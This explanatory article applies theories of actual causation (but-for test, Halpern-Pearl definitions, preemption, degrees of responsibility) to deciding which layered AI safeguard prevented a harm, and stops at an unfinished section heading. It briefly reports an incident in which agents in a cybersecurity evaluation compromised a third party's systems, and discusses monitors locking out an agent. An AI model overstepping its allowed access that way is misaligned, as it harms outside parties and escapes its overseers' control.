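# Establishing whether a deployed AI safeguard caused a safe outcome

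## What it means for a safeguard to have caused a safe outcome

A safeguard is any part of a deployed AI system meant to prevent harm, such as a filter on incoming requests, a model's trained refusals, a filter on the model's answers, or a supervisor that can halt an agent. A safe outcome is a case in which a specified harm did not occur. Whether the safeguard caused the safe outcome is a question of *actual causation*, the relation between one particular event and another. Courts and investigators faced such questions long before AI, when they had to decide what started a fire or which of two wounds killed a victim. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) counts hundreds of papers that propose or criticize a definition of actual causation, in philosophy, law, economics, physics and computer science. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors now argue for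 keeping several definitions in use instead of searching for the right one.

All of these definitions are hard to apply to AI safeguards because developers deliberately layer them, and each added layer makes it harder to tell which ones contributed to a safe outcome. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a model released with training to decline dangerous requests, classifiers that check requests and outputs during a conversation, and later analysis of patterns of misuse. No layer is perfect alone, and the company relies on the combination, an approach known as "defense in depth". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists much the same layers for its Astra model.

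### One request and three claims to the credit

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for working attack code against a hospital's records server. The harm to prevent is the delivery of that code. An input filter, a small classifier that checks requests before they reach the model, blocks the message. The user gets an error notice and no code.

At the next review, three teams claim the credit. The filter team points to the log entry for the block. The team that trained the model replies that the model would have refused anyway. The team behind the output filter, which checks answers before they are sent, cites tests in which its filter caught nearly all code of this kind. The teams can make these competing claims in good faith because different specialists build the different layers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes experts in policy, enforcement, data science, threat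 intelligence and engineering who work on everything from written policy to real-time enforcement.

All three teams may be right, because they are making different claims. People run at least four of them together.

*The safeguard was present.* In the useful sense, this means the safeguard was ready and would have stopped the threat if needed. A filter that is running but would miss the wording of a particular request is installed but not ready. A ready safeguard may never have to act. OpenAI attaches monitors to Astra that can stop unauthorized actions, and its stated goal is for future models to be aligned well enough that such monitors never trigger.

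*The safeguard acted.* This means that the filter blocked content or the model refused. Detection alone is not enough. For example, according to *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the data company Databricks lets customers run a filter in a log-only mode that evaluates each request and records the result but blocks nothing.

*The outcome depended on the safeguard.* Without it, the harm would have occurred. OpenAI makes a similar claim about a harm that did occur, when agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised a third party's systems. Based on retrospective testing, the company believes that the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the incident had they been in place for the evaluation.

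*The safeguard works in general.* Anthropic reports that a new classifier blocks one technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are rates across many requests and don't show what happened in any particular one.

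### Actual and general causation

The claim that a safeguard works in general is one of *general causation*, which philosophers also call type causation. *From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026) gives the standard examples. "Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, while "Alice's smoking caused her cancer" is a claim of actual, or token, causation. Causal studies usually estimate an average effect across a population, which need not match the effect on any individual in it.

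A filter's block rate can differ greatly from the share of cases in which the safe outcome depended on it. Suppose an input filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and the model would refuse 90 of the same 100 without the filter. The outcome can have depended on the filter in at most 10 of the 100 cases, because the model would have refused the other 90. Conversely, a filter that blocks only 5 requests in 100 may be the only reason one of those 5 caused no harm.

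The two kinds of claim also serve different purposes. Claims about general causation are mostly used for prediction. *Type and Token Causality*, a short introduction to the distinction, contrasts this with the backward-looking tasks of explanation, blame and safety assessment, which rely on claims about actual causation. Its example is an accident caused by faulty brakes rather than by the rain or the driver's blood alcohol. A developer needs a general claim to decide which filter to buy, but a claim about actual causation to explain why nothing happened on a particular day.

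General knowledge still matters when judging a single case. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular request without the filter, so investigators must infer it, usually from how the filter and the model behave across many requests. Delbianco and colleagues accept that the evidence is general but insist that the effect is a fact about the individual case. An investigator therefore needs a way to apply general knowledge to one event.

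### Structural causal models

The structural causal model is the standard tool for defining what it means for a safeguard to have caused a safe outcome. It grew out of Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, and the version now in use is largely due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, uses the model to give one of the best-known definitions of actual cause.

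A model consists of a list of variables, each with its possible values, and a set of equations. In simple cases, a variable is 1 if some event occurs and 0 if it does not. The variables that the model is supposed to explain are *endogenous*, and each has an equation that gives its value as a function of the other variables. The remaining variables are *exogenous*, which means that factors outside the model determine their values. A *context* assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable affects itself, directly or through others, each context gives exactly one solution, which can be found by working through the equations in order.

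The hospital request makes a small model, and it will serve as the running example from here on.

| Variable | Value 1 means that | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | a harmful request arrives | from the context | 1 |
| A | the input filter is ready to flag it | from the context | 1 |
| B | the model is ready to refuse it | from the context | 1 |
| F | the filter blocks | F = T and A | 1 |
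| R | the model refuses | R = T and B and not F | 0 |
| H | harm occurs | H = T and not F and not R | 0 |

Strictly, T, A and B in the first three rows each copy one entry of a single exogenous variable U, which is a triple of ones and zeros. In the actual case U is (1, 1, 1), so the filter blocks the request. The model does not refuse, because the request never reaches it, and no harm occurs.

The example leaves out the output filter to keep the arithmetic short. Including it would require a variable C for whether the filter is ready, a variable O for whether it blocks, the equation O = T and C and not F and not R, and "and not O" at the end of the equation for H.

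The equations describe a single occasion, so they can leave out probabilities even though real filters make mistakes and real models answer the same prompt differently on different days. Halpern and Hitchcock defend their equation for a forest fire started by a dropped match in the same way. It means that conditions that day, including the dry wood and the oxygen, were such that this match would start a fire, not that dropped matches always do. Likewise, A = 1 covers the filter's threshold, the wording of the message and whatever else made the filter ready for this request, and B = 1 covers the randomness of the model's sampling on this occasion.

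The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. F = T and A means that the values of T and A fix the value of F, but not the reverse. This direction matters when we ask what would have happened otherwise. To answer that, we perform an *intervention*, which means replacing the equation for a variable with a chosen value, leaving every other equation as it is, and solving again.

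Setting F to 0 tests the model team's assertion that the model would have refused anyway. T, A and B stay at 1 because their equations don't include F. R becomes (1 and 1 and not 0) = 1, and H becomes (1 and not 0 and not 1) = 0, so the assertion is correct in the causal model. But it depends on B being 1, and nobody saw the model refuse this request, so the investigator still has to find evidence for that value.

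Intervening on F means removing only the block and keeping the threat unchanged. This is different from finding a case in which F happened to be 0. If an engineer searches the logs for requests that the filter let through, most will be harmless, with F = 0 because T = 0, so the engineer will learn very little from them about what this harmful request would have done without the filter.

Halpern and Pearl argue that defining causes with a causal model isn't circular, because the model's equations express generic knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses this knowledge to determine what caused a single event, such as the fire of June 10, 2000. Similarly, the equations in the running example give the result of every possible intervention, but people who agree on all these results can still disagree about which safeguard caused the safe outcome.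 The verdict also depends on the model. Halpern and Pearl point out that two closely related models of the same situation can give opposite answers, so the choice of variables is itself open to argument.

The equations can be wrong, too. The equation for R contains "and not F" because in this system a blocked request goes no further. Databricks' product works the same way, and a request that fails an input check never reaches the model. In Anthropic's deployment of Fable 5, however, a blocked request goes to another model, Opus 4.8, so a causal model of that deployment would need a variable for Opus 4.8's answer.

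### The but-for test

The simplest test of actual causation is the *but-for test*: C caused E if E would not have happened without C. David Hume wrote in 1748 that, where one object causes another, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He did not pursue the idea, and the philosopher David Lewis first developed it into a full theory in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states the test for structural models. If X and Y actually have the values x and y, then Y depends on X if there is some other value x′ such that setting X to x′ gives Y a value other than y.

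A safe outcome is an absence of harm, so a safeguard can cause it only if absences can have causes. Lewis came to accept that they can, and that absences can also be causes, as when a gardener's failure to water the plants causes their death. A structural model needs no special rule for absences, because H = 0 (no harm) is a value like any other.

The test succeeds when the example is reduced to one filter, with B and R removed, F = (T and A), and H = (T and not F). When a harmful request arrives and the filter is ready, T = A = F = 1 and H = 0. Setting F to 0 changes H to 1. The harm would have occurred without the block, so the block caused the safe outcome. Setting A to 0 also changes H to 1, because it makes F 0, so the filter's readiness was a cause too. Setting T to 0 leaves H at 0, so the request's arrival correctly does not count as a cause of the absence of harm.

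The test also distinguishes a filter that was merely present from one that the outcome depended on. If no harmful request arrives, the filter is still ready (A = 1), but F and H are both 0, and setting A to 0 would change neither. The outcome was safe, but the filter did not cause it. In a third context, the request arrives but the filter is not ready (A = 0), so H = 1, and setting A to 1 would bring H back to 0. OpenAI's claim about its production safeguards has this form.

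A "yes" from the but-for test is more conclusive than a "no". Lewis held that dependence between two actual events is sufficient for causation but not necessary, and most of the later literature is about cases of causation without dependence.

One of the terms for those cases, "short circuit", has two meanings. Engineers say that a pipeline "short-circuits" when a stop at one stage keeps later stages from running. Drupal's *Guardrails Overview*, part of the documentation for a widely used website system, uses the word this way for a set of checks that stops a request before the remaining sets run. Philosophers of causation use the term for an event that both starts a threat to an outcome and cancels that threat. *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) restates an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, who argued that such an event does not cause the outcome it seems to protect. Below, *early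 exit* means the pipeline design, as in the "and not F" of the running example, and *short circuit* has only the philosophers' meaning.

Simple tests of causation fail in three situations. In the first, a backup would have stopped the threat if the safeguard that acted had not, as the model would have without the filter in the full example. Under the but-for test, neither one then counts as a cause. Philosophers call this preemption, and the modified Halpern-Pearl test handles it by holding some other variables at their actual values. In the second, there was no threat. Under several tests loose enough to handle backups, the safeguard still counts as a cause even though it had nothing to stop, like a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody poisoned. In the third, the safeguard triggered the threat that it later removed, and it counts as a rescue under a test applied only to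 the removal.

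## When another safeguard would have stopped the harm anyway

In the running example, the filter's block fails the but-for test because the model refuses the request when F is set to 0. The readiness of each safeguard also fails when tested alone. Setting A to 0 makes F = 0, so the model again refuses, and setting B to 0 changes nothing because the filter still blocks the request. But setting both F and B to 0 makes R = 0 and H = 1, and the user gets the code, so the safeguards jointly made a difference.

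The but-for test is awkward for developers who build in layers. A filter that stops a harm counts as a cause of the safe outcome if it is the only safeguard, but not if there is a reliable backup, even though the filter does exactly the same thing in both cases.

### Preemption and overdetermination

The running example is preemption with early exit, since the filter's block keeps the request from ever reaching the model.

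In *late preemption*, the backup is already under way but arrives too late. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Nothing interrupted Billy's throw, and his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later if Suzy had not thrown. An AI system has the same structure if it starts the filter and the model at the same time and closes the session as soon as either one stops the request. The model may be halfway through its refusal when the filter blocks the request.

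In *overdetermination*, two or more safeguards each stop the threat, and any one of them would have been enough. Suppose two filters read every request, the system waits for both, and both flag the same request. In the rock-throwing version, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment.

When Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, most people say that her throw broke it and Billy's did not. If both rocks hit at once, there is no reason to call one throw the cause rather than the other. A good test of causation should distinguish the throws in the first case and treat them alike in the second. Under the but-for test, neither throw is individually a cause in either case.

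### The modified Halpern-Pearl test

Halpern and Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again and made it simpler. Under the modified definition, C is an actual cause of E if three conditions hold:

1. C and E both happened.
2. E would not have happened if C had been different while some set of other variables, possibly empty, kept the values they actually had.
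3. C is minimal, which means that no smaller part of C meets the other two conditions.

In symbols, condition 2 requires a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Here M is the model, u is the context, X = x is the candidate cause and φ is the effect. The square brackets contain the interventions, so the formula means that φ is false when we set X to x′ and hold W at w. The variables in W, with their values, are the *witness*. If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also a cause under the modified definition.

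The candidate cause may combine several events, and Halpern calls each of them *part of* a cause. The minimality condition excludes unnecessary events. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

We test whether the filter's block, F = 1, caused the safe outcome, H = 0. Both events happened. The model did not refuse, so R was actually 0, and we may hold it at that value. If we then set F to 0, T is still 1, so H = (1 and not 0 and not 0) = 1, and the harm occurs. F = 1 is a single event, so it has no unnecessary parts to remove. The block therefore caused the safe outcome, with R = 0 as the witness. The filter's readiness, A = 1, passes the same test, because setting A to 0 makes F = 0.

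The model team was right that the model would have refused, but the model's readiness to refuse, B = 1, is not a cause of this safe outcome. Harm requires F = 0, and F depends only on T and A, so changing B alone cannot produce harm, even with other variables held at their actual values. B = 1 is not part of a cause either. Any combination of changes that produces harm must include F or A, each of which is already a cause on its own, so minimality removes B.

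The same analysis gives the same result for Suzy and Billy. The model has variables for whether each of them throws (ST and BT), whether each rock hits the intact bottle (SH and BH), and whether the bottle shatters (BS). Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, so SH = ST. Billy's rock hits only if he throws it and hers does not hit, so BH = BT and not SH, which has the same form as the equation for R. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit, so we hold BH at 0. Setting ST to 0 then gives BS = 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the shattering would depend on it only if SH were 0, and we may hold SH only at its actual value, 1.

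Halpern and Pearl also identify Suzy's throw as the cause in a second model that has no variables for whose rock hits. This answers a possible objection that SH and BH build the answer into the first model. The second model records only whether a rock hits the bottle at each time and whether the bottle is already broken, and a rock can hit only an unbroken bottle. It is also a counterexample to an earlier repair by Lewis, who looked for a chain of events from cause to effect in which each event depends on the one before. The chain fails because the bottle would have been broken at the second moment even if it had not been broken at the first, since Billy's rock would have broken it by then. The test still needs some variable that differs according to which throw broke the bottle, as R does for the two safeguards, or it cannot distinguish the throws.

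### The 2001 and 2005 versions

Both earlier versions let the held variables take values they did not have. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we can imagine that Billy did not throw. But this alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, because we could equally imagine that Suzy did not throw. So these versions add a sufficiency condition. The effect must still happen when the candidate cause has its actual value and the held variables have their imagined values, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

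In the running example, the condition rules out the model's readiness as a cause. Suppose we set F to 0, so that H depends on B. If B = 1, the model refuses and no harm occurs. But R was actually 0, and resetting it to 0 makes H = 1, so the safe outcome no longer holds and B = 1 is not a cause. The modified test gives the same verdict with less work.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl used a story about a prisoner to expose a flaw in the 2001 version. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading of B's gun is a cause of the prisoner's death, because we may imagine that B shot and C did not.

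An AI deployment can have the same structure if a monitor raises an alert, the operator ignores it, and the model refuses the harmful request. If we are allowed to imagine that the operator responded and the model did not refuse, the ignored alert counts as a cause of the safe outcome. The 2005 version prevents this by requiring the outcome to stay safe when we make only some of the imagined changes. The alert fails this requirement because the harm occurs despite it if we remove the refusal but leave the operator inactive. The modified test doesn't need this requirement because it only lets us hold actual facts fixed, and the operator did not actually respond.

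Halpern and Pearl knew in 2005 that they could have required the variables held fixed to keep their actual values, as the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had done in 2001. They wanted the broader version to handle overdetermination. If two arsonists each drop a match and either match alone would burn the forest, we have to imagine that the second match was not dropped to see that the fire depends on the first.

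Even after the 2005 repair, the broader version gives strange results in other cases. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Only A's voters are causes of the victory. But if a third candidate is on the ballot and gets no votes, B's two voters become causes too, because we can imagine eight of A's voters moving to the third candidate, making the count 9–2–8, and then one of B's voters could produce a tie by also moving. Under the modified test, B's voters are not causes. Similarly, a safeguard that had no threat to stop gets credit under the 2001 and 2005 versions, but is not a cause by itself under the modified one.

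The modified test is stricter overall. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under this test is a full cause under both earlier versions.

### Safeguards that run in parallel

Now suppose the developer removes the early exit, so that the filter and the model both process every request to the end. Without the "and not F" term, the equation for R becomes R = T and B. In the actual case, F and R are both 1.

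Setting F to 0 leaves R at 1, so H stays at 0. Holding R at its actual value no longer shows that F = 1 is a cause, because that value is now 1. F = 1 is therefore not a cause, and by the same argument neither is R = 1. Setting both to 0 gives H = 1, so the pair "F = 1 and R = 1" is a cause, and each member is part of a cause. The pair "A = 1 and B = 1" is also a cause, so the model's readiness, which was not part of any cause under early exit, now is. The request, the filter and the training are the same as before, and only the order of processing has changed.

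Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, F = 1 and R = 1 are each full causes. Halpern grants that this is arguably a point in favor of the older versions, and adds that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the modified test. But the modified test distinguishes two designs that the older versions treat alike, and developers need to know which one they have. In the parallel design, the harm is still stopped if one safeguard is lost. When a system needs two components together, such as a classifier that flags requests and a gateway that acts on the flags, each component is a but-for cause because losing either one lets the harm through.

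Checking every candidate by hand is feasible with six variables, but the work grows quickly. Each variable that can affect the outcome may belong to the candidate cause, be held fixed or be left alone, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations for the five variables behind H. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm guaranteed to list all the actual causes under the modified test and nothing else. It works backward from the outcome that did not happen and finds which combinations of values could have produced it. In their experiments on random models, it was practical for up to 15 variables. A pipeline of seven safeguards exceeds that, with 16 variables if we count the threat, the harm, and each safeguard's readiness and action. Woydt and colleagues point out that many methods for explaining the decisions of AI systems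 use plain but-for reasoning, and so miss preemption and overdetermination.

### Removing the backups as well

Another approach is to remove the backups along with the cause. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, develop it for systems that change over time. They start from a history of timed actions and an effect that was false at the beginning and true at the end. They identify the action that brought the effect about, which they call the primary cause, and replace it with an action that does nothing. If the effect still comes about, another action is now its primary cause, so they replace that one too. They repeat this until no primary cause remains, and call the result a "defused situation". They prove that the effect is then gone or the remaining actions are no longer possible, unless conditions already present at the start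 could bring about the effect.

In one example, a nuclear plant's core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, the cooling system fails at 15, someone measures the radiation at 20, and a crew fixes the pipe at 26. The core heats by 35 degrees per second after the rupture and by 100 once the cooling has also failed. It is at 300 degrees when the cooling fails and 800 when someone takes the measurement, and it passes 1,000 two seconds later. The measurement is the last action before the core passes 1,000 degrees, but it doesn't affect the temperature. The primary cause is the cooling failure, which sets off the faster heating. If we replace that failure with an action that does nothing, the core reaches only 685 degrees by the time the crew fixes the pipe, so it doesn't pass 1,000.

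In such systems a backup cause can come before the actual one. Suppose nobody fixes the pipe and the history runs to a second measurement at 40 seconds. Without the cooling failure, the rupture alone would bring the core to 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds. The rupture then becomes the primary cause, and the procedure removes it too.

The same procedure applies to an AI agent with two monitors. Suppose one monitor revokes the agent's credentials and the other revokes them again a second later. Without the first revocation, the second would still lock the agent out. The agent would keep its access if both were removed, so the lockout did depend on the monitors.

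Early exit fits less well, because the backup never appears in the history. If we delete only the filter's block, the request goes through, because the history contains no refusal that we would also need to delete. This amounts to holding R at 0, as in the modified test. "No harm occurred" is also true from the start, so the investigator must choose an effect that is false at first, such as "the system has stopped the request".

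Khan and colleagues warn that their theorem does not prove their definition correct. The theorem would still hold if the cause were defined as the last action in the history that was not already a do-nothing action. Removing backups can confirm that an outcome depended on a group of actions, but it does not determine which action in the group gets the credit. Khan and colleagues use their definition of a primary cause to decide that.

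*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) proposes a simpler test for action histories. The test removes an opening stretch of the history, along with any later actions that this makes impossible. For example, removing a robot's pickup of an object also removes the later drop, because the robot cannot drop what it never picked up. Backup actions that are still possible stay in the history. With the two monitors, removing only the first revocation doesn't change the outcome, because the second still happens. The shortest opening stretch whose removal does change the outcome contains both revocations. The test is easier to apply, but it treats this late preemption as if the two revocations had worked together.

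### Degree of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out how much redundancy there was. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure redundancy with a *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/(k + 1) for a cause and 0 for anything else. Here k is the smallest number of other variables whose actual values we must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. The measure uses the 2001 definition, which allows such changes.

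The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes was decisive, so k = 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

When several safeguards run in parallel and each would stop the request, the outcome depends on any one of them only after we turn off all the others.

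| Safeguards that stop the request | Others to turn off (k) | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 |

Under early exit, the filter's block has a degree of responsibility of 1, because R is already 0 and holding it there changes no actual value (k = 0). The model's readiness has degree 0 because it is not a cause.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. A component with degree 1 may be critical, while a degree of 1/3 in the parallel design means the system can survive any two safeguards failing at once. Teams that want credit would like their own safeguard's degree to be high, but the people responsible for the whole system should want every degree to be low. The degree needs careful interpretation in the early-exit example, because the filter's degree is 1 even though the model was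 available as a backup.

The measure ignores reliability. If two filters both flag a request, each has degree 1/2, even if one catches 99 harmful requests in 100 and the other catches 5. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure nonetheless captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility.

A safeguard's reliability matters when it is uncertain whether it would have stopped the harm. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believed before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. The same calculation works for credit. If a filter and a model run in parallel, the filter is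 certain to block a harmful request, and the model has a 90% chance of refusing it, then the filter's block has degree of responsibility 1/2 when the model also refuses and 1 when it doesn't. The expected degree of responsibility is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

### The braking case

Lawyers have long argued about cases with the opposite outcome, in which harm occurred and either of two failures would have been enough to cause it. Fischer's *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers* discusses a version based on *Saunders System Birmingham Co v Adams*, an Alabama case from 1928. A company rented out a car with faulty brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without ever trying to brake. Correcting only one failure would not have prevented the injury, because the driver would not have used working brakes, and the faulty brakes would not have worked if the driver had pressed the pedal.

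Fischer's basic model has one variable for whether the company repaired the brakes and another for whether the driver applied them. The brakes operate only if both happened, and otherwise the car hits the pedestrian. Swapping the two variables gives the same model, so any definition based only on the equations must treat the company and the driver alike. Each failure is a cause under the 2005 version and part of a cause under the modified one.

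The legal scholar Richard Wright long held that only the driver's failure was a cause. Braking starts with the pedal, so in Wright's view the process failed there and the faulty brakes had no effect. In 2022 Wright changed position and gave priority to the rental company's failure.

To claim preemption, either side would need a variable in the causal model that, when held at its actual value, makes the outcome depend on one party alone, as R = 0 does for the filter. The basic model has no such variable. One could add a variable for "the brakes fail" that is 1 only when someone presses a faulty brake. Holding it at its actual value of 0 makes the injury depend on the driver. But Fischer finds this model unconvincing. It is odd to say that broken brakes fail only when someone uses them, and pressing the pedal seems able to save the pedestrian only through working brakes.

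Evidence that the driver could have steered around the pedestrian would change the model, because there would then be a second way to avoid the accident. Since the brakes still would not work, the injury would depend on whether the driver steered away, and the driver's failure to do so would be the only cause. Evidence that the driver knew the brakes did not work, and did not try them for that reason, would change the model in a different way. Fischer does not think causal models always settle legal disputes, but the parties can use them to identify which facts would matter.

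Teams that disagree about credit for a safe outcome can use the model in the same way. A team that claims sole credit for its filter must identify a fact that distinguishes the filter from the backup. If the filter blocked the request before it reached the model, R = 0 is such a fact. If both safeguards ran and both stopped the request, the team needs evidence of some other difference, because the backup worked too.

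### The objection that the imagined situation is outlandish

The modified test credits the filter by imagining that the request gets past it and that the model is ready to refuse but doesn't. Being ready means that the model would refuse, so this situation breaks the model's own equation, and critics can fairly ask why it should decide whether the filter gets credit. Chockler and Halpern raise the same worry about Suzy and Billy, where the witness requires Billy to throw with perfect aim and miss. They discuss a refinement in which the modeler rules out unreasonable settings. If we rule this one out, we have to imagine instead that Billy did not throw, and Suzy's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. The filter's falls to 1/2 in the same way.

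The modified test would be affected more, because every witness for the filter depends on R = 0. Without R = 0, the block alone is no longer a cause. The smallest cause that includes the block is the pair of the block and the model's readiness, just as it would be if the two safeguards had run in parallel.

Halpern defends holding these values fixed by arguing that they are facts about what happened. When we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Likewise, the model did not refuse this request. Holding R at 0 preserves that fact and is not a prediction of what the model would do if the filter failed.

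Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, concede that holding variables fixed looks ad hoc at first, but defend it as a way to isolate one causal path. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To find the effect through salary alone, we change gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value. The filter's block also affects the outcome along two paths, by stopping the request directly and by keeping the model from refusing. If we remove the block, the model refuses, which hides the block's direct effect. Holding R at 0, so that the model still doesn't refuse, isolates that effect.

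This explains the procedure well, but it does not make the imagined situation any more likely. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) offers another option: grade causes by how normal their best witness is, without requiring any witness to be as normal as the actual world. Under the 2005 version, the filter has a much more ordinary witness than a ready model that fails to refuse. We can set B to 0, meaning that the model was not ready. Models do miss harmful requests, and this breaks no equation. The harm then occurs if F = 0 but not if F = 1.

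The filter can therefore still count as a cause without the strange witness, although anyone who relies on the 2005 version must also accept what it implies about elections and absent threats. The strange combination is harder to avoid for the model's readiness. Under the 2005 version, the readiness is not a cause because we can set F to 0, leave B at 1 and return R to 0, which is the same combination. If we forbid that combination everywhere, the model's readiness becomes a cause too, and neither version then distinguishes the filter that blocked the request from the model that never saw it.

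## When there was no threat to stop

In the running example, suppose a hospital clerk asks the assistant to draft a letter. No harmful request arrives (T = 0), the filter and the model are both ready (A = B = 1), neither acts, and nobody receives attack code. The filter team can truthfully say that its filter was running the whole time, but the outcome would have been the same with the filter switched off.

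In *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), Ned Hall describes police who stand ready all night to deal with any disturbance. Nobody causes one, and the night stays quiet. The police do not cause the quiet, and Hall argued that definitions of causation that credit them with it confuse causing an outcome with safeguarding it. The police do safeguard the quiet, because the night would have stayed quiet even if someone had tried to disturb it. But that describes what would have happened if someone had made trouble, and nobody did that night.

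Under the but-for test, the police did not cause the safe outcome. Under the 2001 and 2005 Halpern-Pearl definitions, they can count as a cause, because those definitions let us suppose that a threat came, and then every safeguard that was ready appears to have prevented harm.

### The antidote example

The standard version of the problem is a story by Christopher Hitchcock. An assassin with a lethal poison has a change of heart and does not put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote that would have neutralized the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Halpern and Hitchcock expect most people to say that the antidote did not cause the survival. Philosophers call the case "bogus prevention".

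The simplest model has three variables, each 0 or 1, and one equation:

survival = max(1 − poison, antidote)

In the actual case, poison is 0 and antidote is 1, so survival is max(1, 1) = 1. Without the antidote, survival is max(1, 0), which is still 1.

The original 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition lets us suppose that the assassin used the poison. Survival is then max(0, antidote), so the victim survives only if the bodyguard adds the antidote. The sufficiency condition also holds, because with the antidote in the coffee the victim survives whether or not we take the poison out again. The antidote is therefore a cause of survival under both this definition and the 2005 version.

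The modified test lets us hold poison only at its actual value of 0, and then the victim survives with or without the antidote. So the antidote is not a cause by itself. If we add the poison and remove the antidote, survival is max(0, 0) = 0, and neither change alone is enough. The absence of poison and the presence of the antidote are therefore a joint cause, of which the antidote is one part. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, since the victim would have died with the poison and without the antidote. He grants that intuitions may differ, and that we may not need a cause for an event that everyone expected.

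The joint cause is an awkward result for a developer because, if parts of causes count as causes, the filter gets some of the credit for every harmless letter the assistant drafts.

No definition of causation that uses only the equations will help. A person survives only if there was no poison or there was an antidote. When two filters check a harmful request in parallel, the outcome is safe only if the first or the second flags it. These equations have the same form, and in each case both conditions are met. Yet we want to credit both filters and not the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. Any solution has to change the equations or add something to them.

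### Adding a variable for what was neutralized

One solution is to add a variable for whether the antidote actually neutralized any poison:

neutralized = poison × antidote

survival = max(1 − poison, neutralized)

The new equations give the same result for survival as before for every combination of poison and antidote, but the tests can now use the actual value of "neutralized", which is 0. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we can still suppose that there was poison, but the victim must then survive when we set "neutralized" back to 0. The victim dies, so the antidote is not a cause.

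The modified test also removes the antidote from the joint cause. If we hold "neutralized" at 0 and change only the poison, survival is max(0, 0) = 0. The absence of poison is therefore a cause by itself, and minimality excludes the antidote. The model's readiness was excluded in the same way in the running example, when the filter had already blocked the request.

*Causality & Control Flow* (2019), which applies causal models to computer programs, calls this solution ad hoc but gives it a more general basis. In these models, a variable can record whether a program reached a particular branch. "Neutralized" is such a variable. It is true only if the program reaches the point where the bodyguard pours antidote into coffee that already contains poison. The actual values of the branch variables show that the antidote was irrelevant to what happened.

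An AI pipeline is a program, so the solution carries over easily. The first model of the running example has no variables for what the safeguards did, and its equation for harm is H = T and not A and not B. For the clerk's letter, T = 0 and A = B = 1. Harm would require changing all three values, so "no harmful request, filter ready, model ready" is a joint cause of the safe outcome, and each kind of readiness is part of that cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each kind of readiness is a full cause.

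With F and R restored to the model, both are 0 because nothing was blocked or refused. Holding them at 0 and setting T to 1 gives H = (1 and not 0 and not 0) = 1. The absence of a harmful request is therefore a cause of the safe outcome by itself, and neither safeguard's readiness is part of any cause. So a filter's readiness gets no credit when the request is benign, provided the model has a variable for an actual block.

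That variable has to mean that the filter stopped a threat, and "blocked" in a log may mean less than that. In the running example F = T and A, so the filter blocks only harmful requests, but real filters also block harmless ones. Suppose the filter wrongly flags the clerk's letter, and let G be 1 when the filter flags any message. With H = T and not G, the flag and the absence of a harmful request form a joint cause of the absence of harm, so the false alarm gets part of the credit. Because the safeguard did something, this case is closer to the antidote story than one in which the filter was only running. As before, we add a variable, F = T and G, and let H depend on F instead of G. The flag is then no longer part of the cause.

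### Defaults and normality

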